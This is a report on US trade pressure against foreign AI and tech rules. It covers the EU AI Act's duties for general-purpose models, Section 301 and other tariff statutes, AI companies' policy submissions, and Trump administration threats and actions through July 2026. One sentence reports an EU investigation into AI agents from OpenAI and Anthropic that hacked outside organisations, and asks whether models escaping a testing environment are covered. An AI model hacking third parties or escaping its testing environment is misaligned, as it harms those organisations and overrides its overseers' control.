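# US trade pressure against foreign AI rules such as the EU AI Act

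## Which foreign rules are in dispute, and what trade tools can the United States use against them?

Since early 2025, American AI companies, trade associations and policy groups have asked the US government to treat certain foreign technology rules as trade barriers, and to bargain over them or retaliate. Their main target is the EU AI Act, a 2024 European Union law that sets duties by level of risk. They also object to European copyright law and the EU's rules for online platforms. The Trump administration has adopted some of these complaints and has threatened tariffs over platform rules and national taxes on digital companies. The laws differ a good deal in what they require of an AI developer, though news reports often treat them all as one dispute over "EU tech rules". The EU generally answers that its laws apply to anyone who sells in its market, whatever the seller's nationality.

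### What the AI Act requires of an American developer

The EU AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It also covers providers outside the EU if people inside the EU use their system's output. A general-purpose AI model is one that can be used for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

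The *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI models from the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts almost any way of supplying a model to customers as placing it on the market. Examples include a download, a cloud service, an app that contains the model, and an interface that lets other companies' software use it. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

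The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

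The basic duties on the European Commission's *Article 53* page mostly require providers to document and disclose information. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, following an official template. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

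Further obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could do damage across the EU market or to public safety. The law presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also give this classification to models below the threshold.

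Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

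Open-source release brings no exemption here.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but loses some legal certainty, because it has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

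The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could therefore be fined up to €6 billion. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Press accounts sometimes quote 7%, but according to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* page, that rate applies to the few AI practices that the Act bans outright. It has little to do with a model developer's routine duties.

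The duties arrive in stages. The dates below combine the Commission's guidance with the amended timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including by fines |
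| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, set the last two dates, replacing earlier ones. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to American laboratories, are already enforceable. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

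### Copyright, platform rules and digital taxes

Of the other disputed rules, the copyright opt-out affects AI most directly. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which includes AI training, unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. The AI Act requires model providers to identify and respect these reservations, and one of its recitals extends this expectation to models trained outside the EU. An American developer may therefore need a policy for complying with EU copyright law even if it believes its training is lawful in the United States.

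The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, systemic risks and transparency, with the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines. It applies to AI used in these services, for example to rank posts or generate search answers, but sets no duties for training a model.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the conduct of the largest platforms to protect competition. It can affect AI, for example when a company uses its control of a phone's operating system to favour its own assistant, but it poses little risk to a developer without such a platform. American lawmakers argue that the DSA and DMA fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, a charge the Commission has consistently rejected (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

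Digital services taxes are furthest from AI policy. They are national taxes on the revenue that large digital companies earn locally, typically from advertising or online marketplaces. An AI company might owe one if it sells enough advertising in the country, but the tax does not regulate its models.

EU rules also matter to American companies because they can spread beyond Europe. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to shape rules abroad through the size of its market, without coercion. Companies apply the European standard everywhere because it is simpler than running separate versions of a product, and foreign governments copy the European law. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, spread in both ways.

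In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok argues that the Brussels effect is weaker for AI because many countries now want their own models and data rules, and some European politicians call the AI Act too heavy. If he is right, the dispute matters less globally than a similar one over privacy law would have, though companies face the cost of selling in Europe either way.

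### From protest notes to tariffs

The mildest American tool is a diplomatic objection, made through a letter, a meeting or a formal protest from an embassy. The next mildest is the annual report on foreign trade barriers by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices. For each country, the report lists import duties and non-tariff barriers, which are other rules or practices that make it harder for foreign firms to sell there. An entry carries no penalty, but the other government can learn from it what Washington will raise, and companies can cite it as an official text.

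Trade agreements go further because the other side makes commitments. A partner can promise not to tax digital services, or not to demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, as the United States, Mexico and Canada promised one another in their 2020 agreement. Under Section 301, such a promise also changes what the United States may do later.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR investigate unfair foreign practices and retaliate against them. The United States can also impose tariffs under other statutes, some of which require no finding about the foreign rule. Export controls and visa bans are the harshest tools, though they do different kinds of harm. The Commerce Department could, for example, make a country's access to advanced AI chips depend on its policies, which would hurt that country's whole AI sector and reduce American chipmakers' sales. A visa ban does almost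 no economic harm, but it makes a regulatory dispute personal by targeting individual officials or campaigners.

### How a Section 301 case works

A company or trade association can petition USTR, which then has 45 days to decide whether to open a case. USTR can also open a case on its own initiative. It must request consultations with the foreign government on the day it opens a case, according to the Congressional Research Service.

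USTR then investigates, and its findings determine whether action is mandatory or discretionary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). If the foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens US commerce, USTR must act, subject to some exceptions. If the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce, USTR may act, but the U.S. Code (2024) also requires it to judge that action is appropriate. A clause in a trade agreement is therefore worth having because it can move a later complaint from the discretionary class to the mandatory one.

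A complaint about the AI Act would probably rest on the discretionary test. It would be harder to prove that the Act is "discriminatory" than that it is "unreasonable", because the Act applies to French and American providers in the same words and a complainant would have to argue from its effects. A practice can be unreasonable if it is unfair and inequitable, even if it breaches no international obligation. The statute's definition of commerce includes services and investment as well as goods, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes, so access to a model over the internet counts. Because the legal bar is low, the decision to bring such a case would be mainly political.

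If a case does not involve a trade agreement, USTR has twelve months after opening it to make a determination. It then has 30 days to put any action into effect, and can delay the action by up to 180 more days, for instance if talks are making progress. If USTR used all the time allowed, the first duty would take effect about 19 months after the case opened. Any action ends after four years unless an American industry that benefits from it asks for it to continue.

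The remedies include import duties, fees or restrictions on foreign services, the withdrawal of trade concessions, and a settlement in which the other government drops or changes the practice. USTR can pick goods unrelated to the complaint, so a dispute about model documentation could lead to a duty on wine.

The nearest precedent for a digital rule is USTR's 2019–2021 case against France's digital services tax, which used the discretionary route. To illustrate retaliation with invented figures, suppose such a tax takes $400 million a year from American companies. A 25% duty on $1.6 billion of imports would collect the same amount if imports did not fall. But they would fall, and much of the duty's purpose is to make exporters who lose sales press their own government to settle. This calculation is much harder for the AI Act because its burden consists of staff time, delayed launches and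 legal risk, which do not appear in tax receipts.

From the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 until Trump's first term, the United States used Section 301 mainly to prepare cases for the WTO to settle. Trump has been more willing to retaliate without waiting for a WTO ruling.

### What the Supreme Court took away

In 2025 President Trump also turned to what he took to be a faster tool, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains that the act lets the President block, prohibit or restrict certain foreign transactions once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. Trump used it to impose tariffs without first having to investigate any foreign rule. The American Society of International Law lists a 10% baseline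 on imports from all trading partners, up to 25% on Canada and Mexico, and up to 145% on some Chinese goods.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. The Court's main reason, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, was that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The affected tariffs had already brought in more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and the administration imposed replacements within hours under Section 122 of the Trade Act.

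The remaining statutes vary in how well they fit a dispute over digital rules. Section 122 addresses balance-of-payments problems and allows duties of up to 15% for 150 days, unless Congress extends them. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 requires a finding that imports of a product threaten national security, which has no natural link to how Europe regulates AI. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 does address discrimination against American commerce, and it allows duties of up to 50%. IEEPA still allows the President to block transactions, a far blunter measure than a tariff.

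Section 301 targets foreign practices and sets no maximum tariff rate, so it is now the most obvious basis for a large tariff over a digital rule. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes Trump's threat against EU countries that plan new digital services taxes. A 100% rate exceeds the limits of both Section 122 and Section 338. To impose it under Section 301, USTR would first have to open a case, request consultations and make a finding against the taxes.

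## What did AI companies and policy groups ask Washington to do, and do their arguments hold?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan, the administration's upcoming AI strategy. It later published 10,068 responses. Google, OpenAI and a group of trade associations wanted Washington to oppose foreign AI rules, but none asked for tariffs or a Section 301 case. They mostly proposed diplomacy, technical standards and clauses in trade agreements.

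Foreign rules were also a secondary concern. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to classify the whole set. They found five main themes, which were speed versus safety, federal versus state law, infrastructure, accountability and open-source models. Companies complained most about American regulation, and many wanted a federal law to override the growing number of state AI laws.

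### Google, OpenAI and the trade associations

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains the most detailed foreign policy proposals. The company wanted "an active international economic policy", with strong digital trade rules in future agreements and more money for the State and Commerce Department programmes that promote American digital exports. It thought governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. It also asked Washington to oppose compulsory disclosures that reveal trade secrets or help attackers get round a model's safeguards, the only point at which it mentioned the EU.

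The disclosure complaint applies only partly to the AI Act. Competitors don't see the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, but they can read the public summary of training content, so Google's objection is stronger there.

Google's most specific proposal was that a company would work with its home government to test a powerful model for national-security risks, and other governments would accept the result without repeating the test. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". Trade agreements already do something similar for some manufactured goods, and the proposal would avoid much duplicated work. But it depends on a home test that foreign governments trust, and in the same document Google proposed that American evaluations be voluntary. The EU would have given up a legal duty in return for a voluntary test of a narrower set of risks. A stricter American system would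 have made the offer easier to accept.

OpenAI's submission concentrated on copyright. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from applying their own laws to American AI companies, and to find out whether other countries were restricting American companies' access to data. He criticised the EU's copyright opt-out and a British plan for a similar one, but did not say how Washington should stop either.

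OpenAI did discuss a stronger tool, access to advanced American chips, but not as a way to change foreign AI rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers for access to these chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and admit more countries to the top one if they committed to "democratic AI principles". Washington could in theory have made lighter AI regulation part of that test, but OpenAI did not suggest this. Its proposed middle tier was for countries that had let restricted chips or other American technology leak to China and its allies. For friendly countries, it recommended only that diplomats encourage regulators to adopt "pro-growth" safety policies.

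Fourteen trade associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, were blunter in a letter to President Trump on 12 March 2025. They asked him to use diplomatic and economic tools to deter foreign governments from adopting harmful AI rules, to include AI in any new trade negotiation, and to protect against the forced disclosure of source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They criticised the EU's rules and warned about Brazil's plans. The associations didn't mention tariffs, though "economic tools" could include them. They praised the digital trade rules that Trump negotiated with Mexico, Canada and Japan in his first term as precedents.

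Neither the two companies nor the associations named the Digital Services Act (DSA). The associations came closest to the platform and tax disputes when they objected to onerous taxes on American companies. Google may have had objections to the DSA, but it did not raise them in this consultation. These texts therefore do not show that the companies or associations requested a campaign against European content rules.

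### Meta, R Street and Anthropic

Meta's submission was mainly about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Carvão and colleagues quote its opposition to export controls on these models and its complaints about state laws. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* adds that Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted work is fair use, which under American law needs no permission from the copyright holder. Neither account mentions a request about foreign rules, though neither was written to find one.

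In public Meta was much more direct. Its global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in Brussels in early February 2025 that action against American technology companies was pushing Europe "to the sidelines" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). Later that month he told the Munich Security Conference that Meta "won't hesitate" to seek Trump's help against discriminatory EU policies (Jackson, 2025, *Meta Will Escalate Any Concerns of Unfair E.U. Regulation to Trump*). This was closer to a call for retaliation than anything in Google's or OpenAI's submissions. But Kaplan was talking about EU regulation generally, and Meta, as the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has at least as much at stake in the platform rules as in the AI Act. Meta has also lobbied the EU directly, asking it in a March 2026 submission to halt new digital legislation until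 it had reviewed and reformed the existing laws (Meta, 2026).

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, called Europe's approach to digital technology "disastrous" in its response to the White House and urged the United States to keep to a different one. It did not recommend any trade measure or mention the DSA.

Adam Thierer, who wrote that response, went slightly further before a House subcommittee in May 2025. He warned that American developers could get squeezed between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local laws. He said Congress should address both, but the only remedy he described was a moratorium on state and local AI rules. Two months later, R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* backed diplomacy to counter Chinese influence over AI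 governance, but it also proposed no trade remedy for European rules. Thierer's testimony is therefore good evidence that American critics saw EU regulation as a threat, but not that they wanted tariffs over it.

The American AI industry was not united behind lighter rules, at home or abroad. Anthropic wanted to use economic diplomacy for nearly the opposite purpose. According to Carvão and colleagues, it proposed agreements under which countries with a high risk of chip smuggling would align their export controls with US controls. It also accepted that developers should have to test their models if there is evidence of critical national-security risks.

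### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

Google wrote that some governments wanted to burden AI development "often in ways that would primarily affect U.S. companies", but it gave no examples or figures. In the next sentence, it asked Washington to deter measures that restrict development "by U.S. and local companies". If local companies suffer too, the complaint is that the rules are too heavy, which under Section 301 is a claim that they are "unreasonable" rather than "discriminatory".

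The AI Act's wording is neutral, so the best evidence for calling it discriminatory is the effect of its computing threshold for systemic risk. Few companies can afford to train models at that scale, and many of those that can are American. Trade negotiators are right to watch for rules that are neutral on paper but fall mainly on foreign companies.

The uneven effect has a fairly good reason in this case, though. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do, and the Act puts its heaviest duties on the most capable models. Those duties would also apply to a European developer that crossed the computing threshold, and an American start-up below it would normally be exempt. The threshold would look more suspicious if the EU had set it just above Europe's largest model, or if computing were unrelated to risk.

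The threshold is still a crude measure. A developer that trains very efficiently could build a strong model and stay under it, so the rule might exempt a Chinese rival while covering an American company. The Commission can reduce this problem by classifying models below the threshold as systemic.

Uneven enforcement would be better evidence of discrimination than the wording or the threshold, but in 2025 there was no enforcement to examine because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. European companies have also objected to the rules. In its coverage of Meta's dispute with the EU, Music AI noted that more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, feared the rules would hold back AI in the region. Their complaint supports the claim that the rules are burdensome, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Europe designed them to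 protect its own industry.

The charge of discrimination is more plausible against the platform laws than against the AI Act, because the platform laws' heaviest duties fall on a small group of very large, mostly American services. The charge may still fail there, and a finding that the DMA discriminates would not show that the AI Act does.

### Do they slow innovation and help China?

The argument is that European rules slow AI in Europe, and that this slowdown harms the United States and helps China.

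For the AI Act, the evidence offered for the first step was thin. The R Street Institute wrote that people already cited the Act as a major factor "driving some AI innovators to flee the continent". Its source was one news article about a Dutch company, Bird, published on 24 February 2025. That was three weeks after the Act's first bans took effect and more than five months before any duties for general-purpose models. A company may well move in anticipation of a law, and that would be a real drawback of the law. But one company's explanation can't show how common such moves are.

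Thierer made a broader comparison between the United States and Europe. In the 1990s Congress left the internet lightly regulated, and by 2022 the American digital economy had a gross output of more than $4 trillion and 8.9 million jobs. Europe regulated more and has far fewer large technology companies. Most of that gap opened long before the AI Act, so the Act can't have caused it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of regulation from those of other differences, such as the supply of venture capital or the ease of selling across one large market with one main language. Thierer may be right that AI rules will repeat the pattern, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

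Delayed products would be better evidence. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* attributes the slow European launch of Meta's AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses to the continent's "stringent regulations". The delay harmed Meta and its European customers in a concrete way, but it is less clear how much of it the AI Act caused, since glasses with a camera also raise questions under privacy law. A comparison of launch dates for many products, with the legal reason for each delay, would be much stronger evidence than what the submissions offered.

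The companies' response to the EU's code of practice also indicates how heavy the burden is. In February 2025 Kaplan called the draft requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", and Google's Kent Walker called the draft a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media. Google nonetheless signed the final version, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Kaplan as saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint is a reasonable ground for refusing a voluntary document, but a weaker objection to the Act itself, which binds Meta whether or not it signs.

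Most of the large American developers evidently decided they could accept the final code. Signing offered the prospect of lighter scrutiny, so their signatures don't prove that the burden is small. The drafters may also have changed the code in their favour. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies weakened the code, and quotes a confidential Meta lobbying paper that called the second draft "regulatory overreach". If the campaign group is right, companies got significant changes through ordinary lobbying in Brussels, without any American tariff.

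Supporters of the argument didn't explain its second step well enough. If Europe slows down its own developers, their American competitors should benefit. The United States would lose only if American companies lost sales in Europe or changed what they build for everyone else. Thierer and Lehane both had the second possibility in mind. Lehane observed that some American state bills follow the EU's model and that such laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones.

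Lehane has a point about enforcement, because a Chinese developer that offers its model as a free download and has no office or assets in Europe would be hard to fine. But a Chinese company that wants to sell to European businesses faces the same Act as OpenAI. Neither company has to follow the Act outside Europe, though it might choose to if one product for all markets is cheaper. The disadvantage to American companies therefore depends on how much the European version of a model changes the global one, and none of the submissions includes an attempt to measure that.

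OpenAI, Meta and R Street pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong open reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 was good evidence that China was close behind, but it could not show how European rules affected model developers because those rules had not yet begun to apply. R Street itself noted that Chinese developers had made major advances despite American export controls on chips. If a shortage of hardware did not stop them, European documentation requirements seem unlikely to decide the race. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before most people had heard of the company.

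### Does foreign copyright law reach training in the United States?

OpenAI's complaint about copyright has a firmer factual basis than the other two arguments. Suppose a French newspaper reserves its rights, and an American company copies its articles onto a server in Virginia to train a model. Copyright is territorial, so American law governs the copying. But if the company then sells the model in Europe, the AI Act's recital on training abroad suggests that it should have respected the newspaper's reservation. However, a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no duty of its own.

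The company could train a separate frontier model for Europe, but that would be very expensive. It is more likely to respect the opt-out everywhere or stay out of the European market. So in practice, a European rule can affect what an American company does in the United States.

It is harder to argue that this is illegitimate, because countries often set conditions on how foreign companies make the products they sell there. The United States, for example, bans imports made with forced labour anywhere in the world. American companies can still train models as American law allows if they don't sell those models in Europe. Staying out of Europe is not much of an option for a company with global ambitions, but most rules in a large market put companies in the same position.

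Lehane also argued that opt-outs make the supply of training data less predictable, particularly for small companies. This is plausible, since a start-up has fewer lawyers and engineers to track reservations across millions of websites. But the European system also allows developers to use works without a licence unless the owners have opted out. Google's submission described "text-and-data mining exceptions", alongside fair use, as critical to AI, but did not discuss the opt-out. Britain was also proposing an exception that developers had previously lacked. OpenAI's real objection was that these permissions were narrower than the one it hoped for in the United States.

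Its claim about China went well beyond the evidence. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He didn't estimate how much material the opt-outs remove or how much worse a model would be without it. Platformer found it absurd to suggest that paying for data would make the United States lose immediately. A weaker version of the claim holds up better. A developer that ignores copyright has some advantage over one that obeys it, and the advantage grows as more copyright holders opt out.

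More than 400 entertainers, including Ben Stiller, Mark Ruffalo and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that there was no reason to weaken copyright for AI and that AI companies could negotiate licences like any other industry. Many members of the public seem to have agreed. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 responses without detailed policy proposals, in which a dominant theme was that AI companies were stealing creative work. But people who respond to a government consultation are not a representative sample of the public.

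R Street responded to the case for licensing by arguing that it would favour the largest companies, because only they could afford it. This is a serious objection to requiring a licence for every work, but a weaker one against an opt-out system like the EU's.

The entertainers were objecting to a change in American law, but their objection also weakens Washington's position abroad. Lehane himself listed the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". American diplomats who asked Europe to drop its opt-out would have been asking for a freedom to train AI that American law had not yet settled.

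## What has the Trump administration done?

The Trump administration criticised foreign AI regulation from its first weeks, but it used its strongest tools (tariff threats, visa bans and Section 301 announcements) mostly against fines on large platforms, content rules and digital taxes. Some of its language was broad enough to cover the AI Act too.

### A speech and a memorandum, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, also quotes him calling European tech rules "a terrible mistake" for both Europe and the United States. This was only a statement, but it was directly about AI. Vance also warned against letting "massive players" dominate AI and use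 it for censorship, so he was not simply repeating what the largest companies wanted.

Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum against what its title calls "overseas extortion" of American companies. He told USTR to decide whether to use Section 301 to investigate countries with digital services taxes, such as France, Britain, Italy and Spain. The memorandum itself imposed no penalties on foreign governments. His first administration had opened similar cases, and the Biden administration ended them in 2021 after negotiations. In April 2026 Velliet still found it unclear whether USTR would reopen them.

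Vance's speech and Trump's memorandum came before the trade associations wrote to Trump on 12 March and before the public consultation on the AI Action Plan closed on 15 March.

### The AI Action Plan and the Turnberry deal, July 2025

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which said that America's private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". According to the R Street Institute's summary, the plan's diplomatic proposals included countering Chinese influence over AI governance.

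At the plan's launch, Trump also said that the United States could not make AI companies pay copyright royalties and still beat China, because it had to "play by the same set of rules". OpenAI had argued much the same in March. Trump was talking about American policy, not demanding that the EU drop its copyright opt-out.

The same month, USTR opened a Section 301 case on Brazil's digital and payment policies, according to *The U.S. Should Threaten A Section 301 Investigation* (Romano, 2026). By November 2026, USTR (2026) was inviting comments on changes to its "Section 301 action" against Brazil, so the dispute had gone beyond an investigation. The trade associations had warned Trump about Brazil's plans for AI, but that was a separate complaint.

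In late July the United States and the EU reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. It capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and a joint statement followed in August. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer later said the deal contained language about "no discrimination against US digital actors" and fair treatment for them, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

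A promise not to discriminate settles little, because the two sides disagree about what discrimination is. The Commission denies that its platform laws single out American companies, so it can make that promise and keep all of those laws. The DSA's heaviest duties begin at 45 million users in the EU, and France taxes digital companies with more than €750 million in global revenue and €25 million in France. Velliet argues that these thresholds catch mostly American companies because those companies dominate the market, not because of their nationality. Greer sees the same list of companies as evidence of a broken promise.

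The promise could still have legal value to Washington. If the deal counts as a trade agreement, a breach would generally require the US to act under Section 301.

### From tariff threats to visa bans, August to December 2025

In early August Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American embassies in Europe to campaign against the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). He told diplomats to discuss its costs with local officials, propose amendments and investigate suspected censorship. This was a mild step, but far more organised than anything Vance had announced against AI rules.

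Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose rules "attack our incredible American tech companies". He also threatened to restrict those countries' access to American technology, including advanced chips. The Hill described the targets as "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes. The AI Act could fall under that description, but Trump complained about taxes and rules for digital companies in general.

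The threatened chip restrictions would have affected AI much more than the platform rules that provoked the threat. A country without access to Nvidia's processors would find it hard to train or run large models. In March 2026 the Commerce Department considered requiring American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, which would have given Washington a ready way to carry out such a threat, but it appears to have suspended the proposal within about a week.

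In September, after the EU fined Google, Trump threatened a Section 301 case and also cited earlier fines on Apple and Google. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the EU would have to relax its digital rules before it could get the lower American tariffs it wanted on steel and aluminium. He urged the EU to "solve" its outstanding cases against Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Lutnick's threat was easier to carry out than most because the steel duties were already in force. The United States only had to keep them in place, which required no investigation or finding about a digital law. Lutnick used the duties as a bargaining chip even though their legal basis is national security, under Section 232.

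Early in December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for violating the DSA. Many American officials and members of Congress responded on X. Velliet found that they posted about European digital rules at four times the monthly average for the rest of the year. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, came close to making military support depend on a content law when he wrote that European countries could not rely on American protection while undermining American security through the EU.

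USTR then threatened European companies by name, including the delivery group DHL, the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, along with Amadeus, Capgemini and Publicis, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. USTR said these firms had enjoyed free access to the American market for years, and that American law allowed it to impose fees or restrictions on foreign services. A person familiar with the matter said USTR was preparing a Section 301 investigation.

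The complaint was about European policies towards American service companies rather than AI in particular, and Mistral was named as a possible target of retaliation. Restrictions on Mistral would have hurt one of the few European developers that compete with OpenAI and Google, even though most of the rules in dispute have little to do with training models.

On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had reminded Musk of his duties under the DSA. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Rubio, who had first suggested such bans in May, accused the five of censorship and said he was ready to "expand this list if others do not reverse course".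 Four of them had never had the power to enforce the DSA, so the bans were probably meant to discourage campaigners as well as regulators.

### Talks and new tariffs, early 2026

After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, the administration turned to Section 301 to rebuild them. In March, USTR opened cases on excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including the EU. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), officials had come close to admitting that the purpose was to restore the old tariffs. Separate cases on goods made with forced labour led in July to duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, again including the EU. The EU therefore faced Section 301 tariffs in 2026 that were unrelated to its digital laws.

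On digital rules, the administration spent the spring mostly in talks with the EU. Greer said in April that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, includes the quotation and plans for a Section 301 case on the DMA in case the talks failed.

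Greer also said that month he did not want investigations "to have tariffs just for tariffs' sake", The Korea Times (2026) reported. He gave France as an example of a good outcome because it had held off on raising its digital services tax to 6%, and he said Washington had helped prevent the increase. Some evidence supports this. Republicans in Congress had threatened "aggressive retaliatory action", and French wine and spirits producers, fearing that retaliation would hurt them, lobbied against the increase. Washington also raised concerns about South Korean rules that could affect Google, X and Meta.

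In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that were planning new digital services taxes. The earlier pressure on France had also targeted taxes that did not exist yet.

### The fine on Google and the announced investigation, July 2026

The most serious confrontation over platform rules began in the third week of July. Stanciuc reported on 21 July that American lawmakers had asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA. Twenty-five members of the House of Representatives signed the letter, according to ITIF (2026). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under the DMA after finding that it had favoured its own search services and stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store.

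Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), objecting to the fine and to two recent DMA measures on Android and Google Search. He said the two measures amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft". The complaint resembles Google's earlier objection to AI disclosure rules that expose trade secrets, but Greer did not mention the AI Act. He said that a real dialogue with Brussels "can only take place during a ceasefire".

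Greer also complained that the EU's fines on Google came to more than 2% of the EU budget. That comparison makes the fines sound large but doesn't show that they were unfair or discriminatory. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion in the previous year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), so the July fine was about 0.25% of that.

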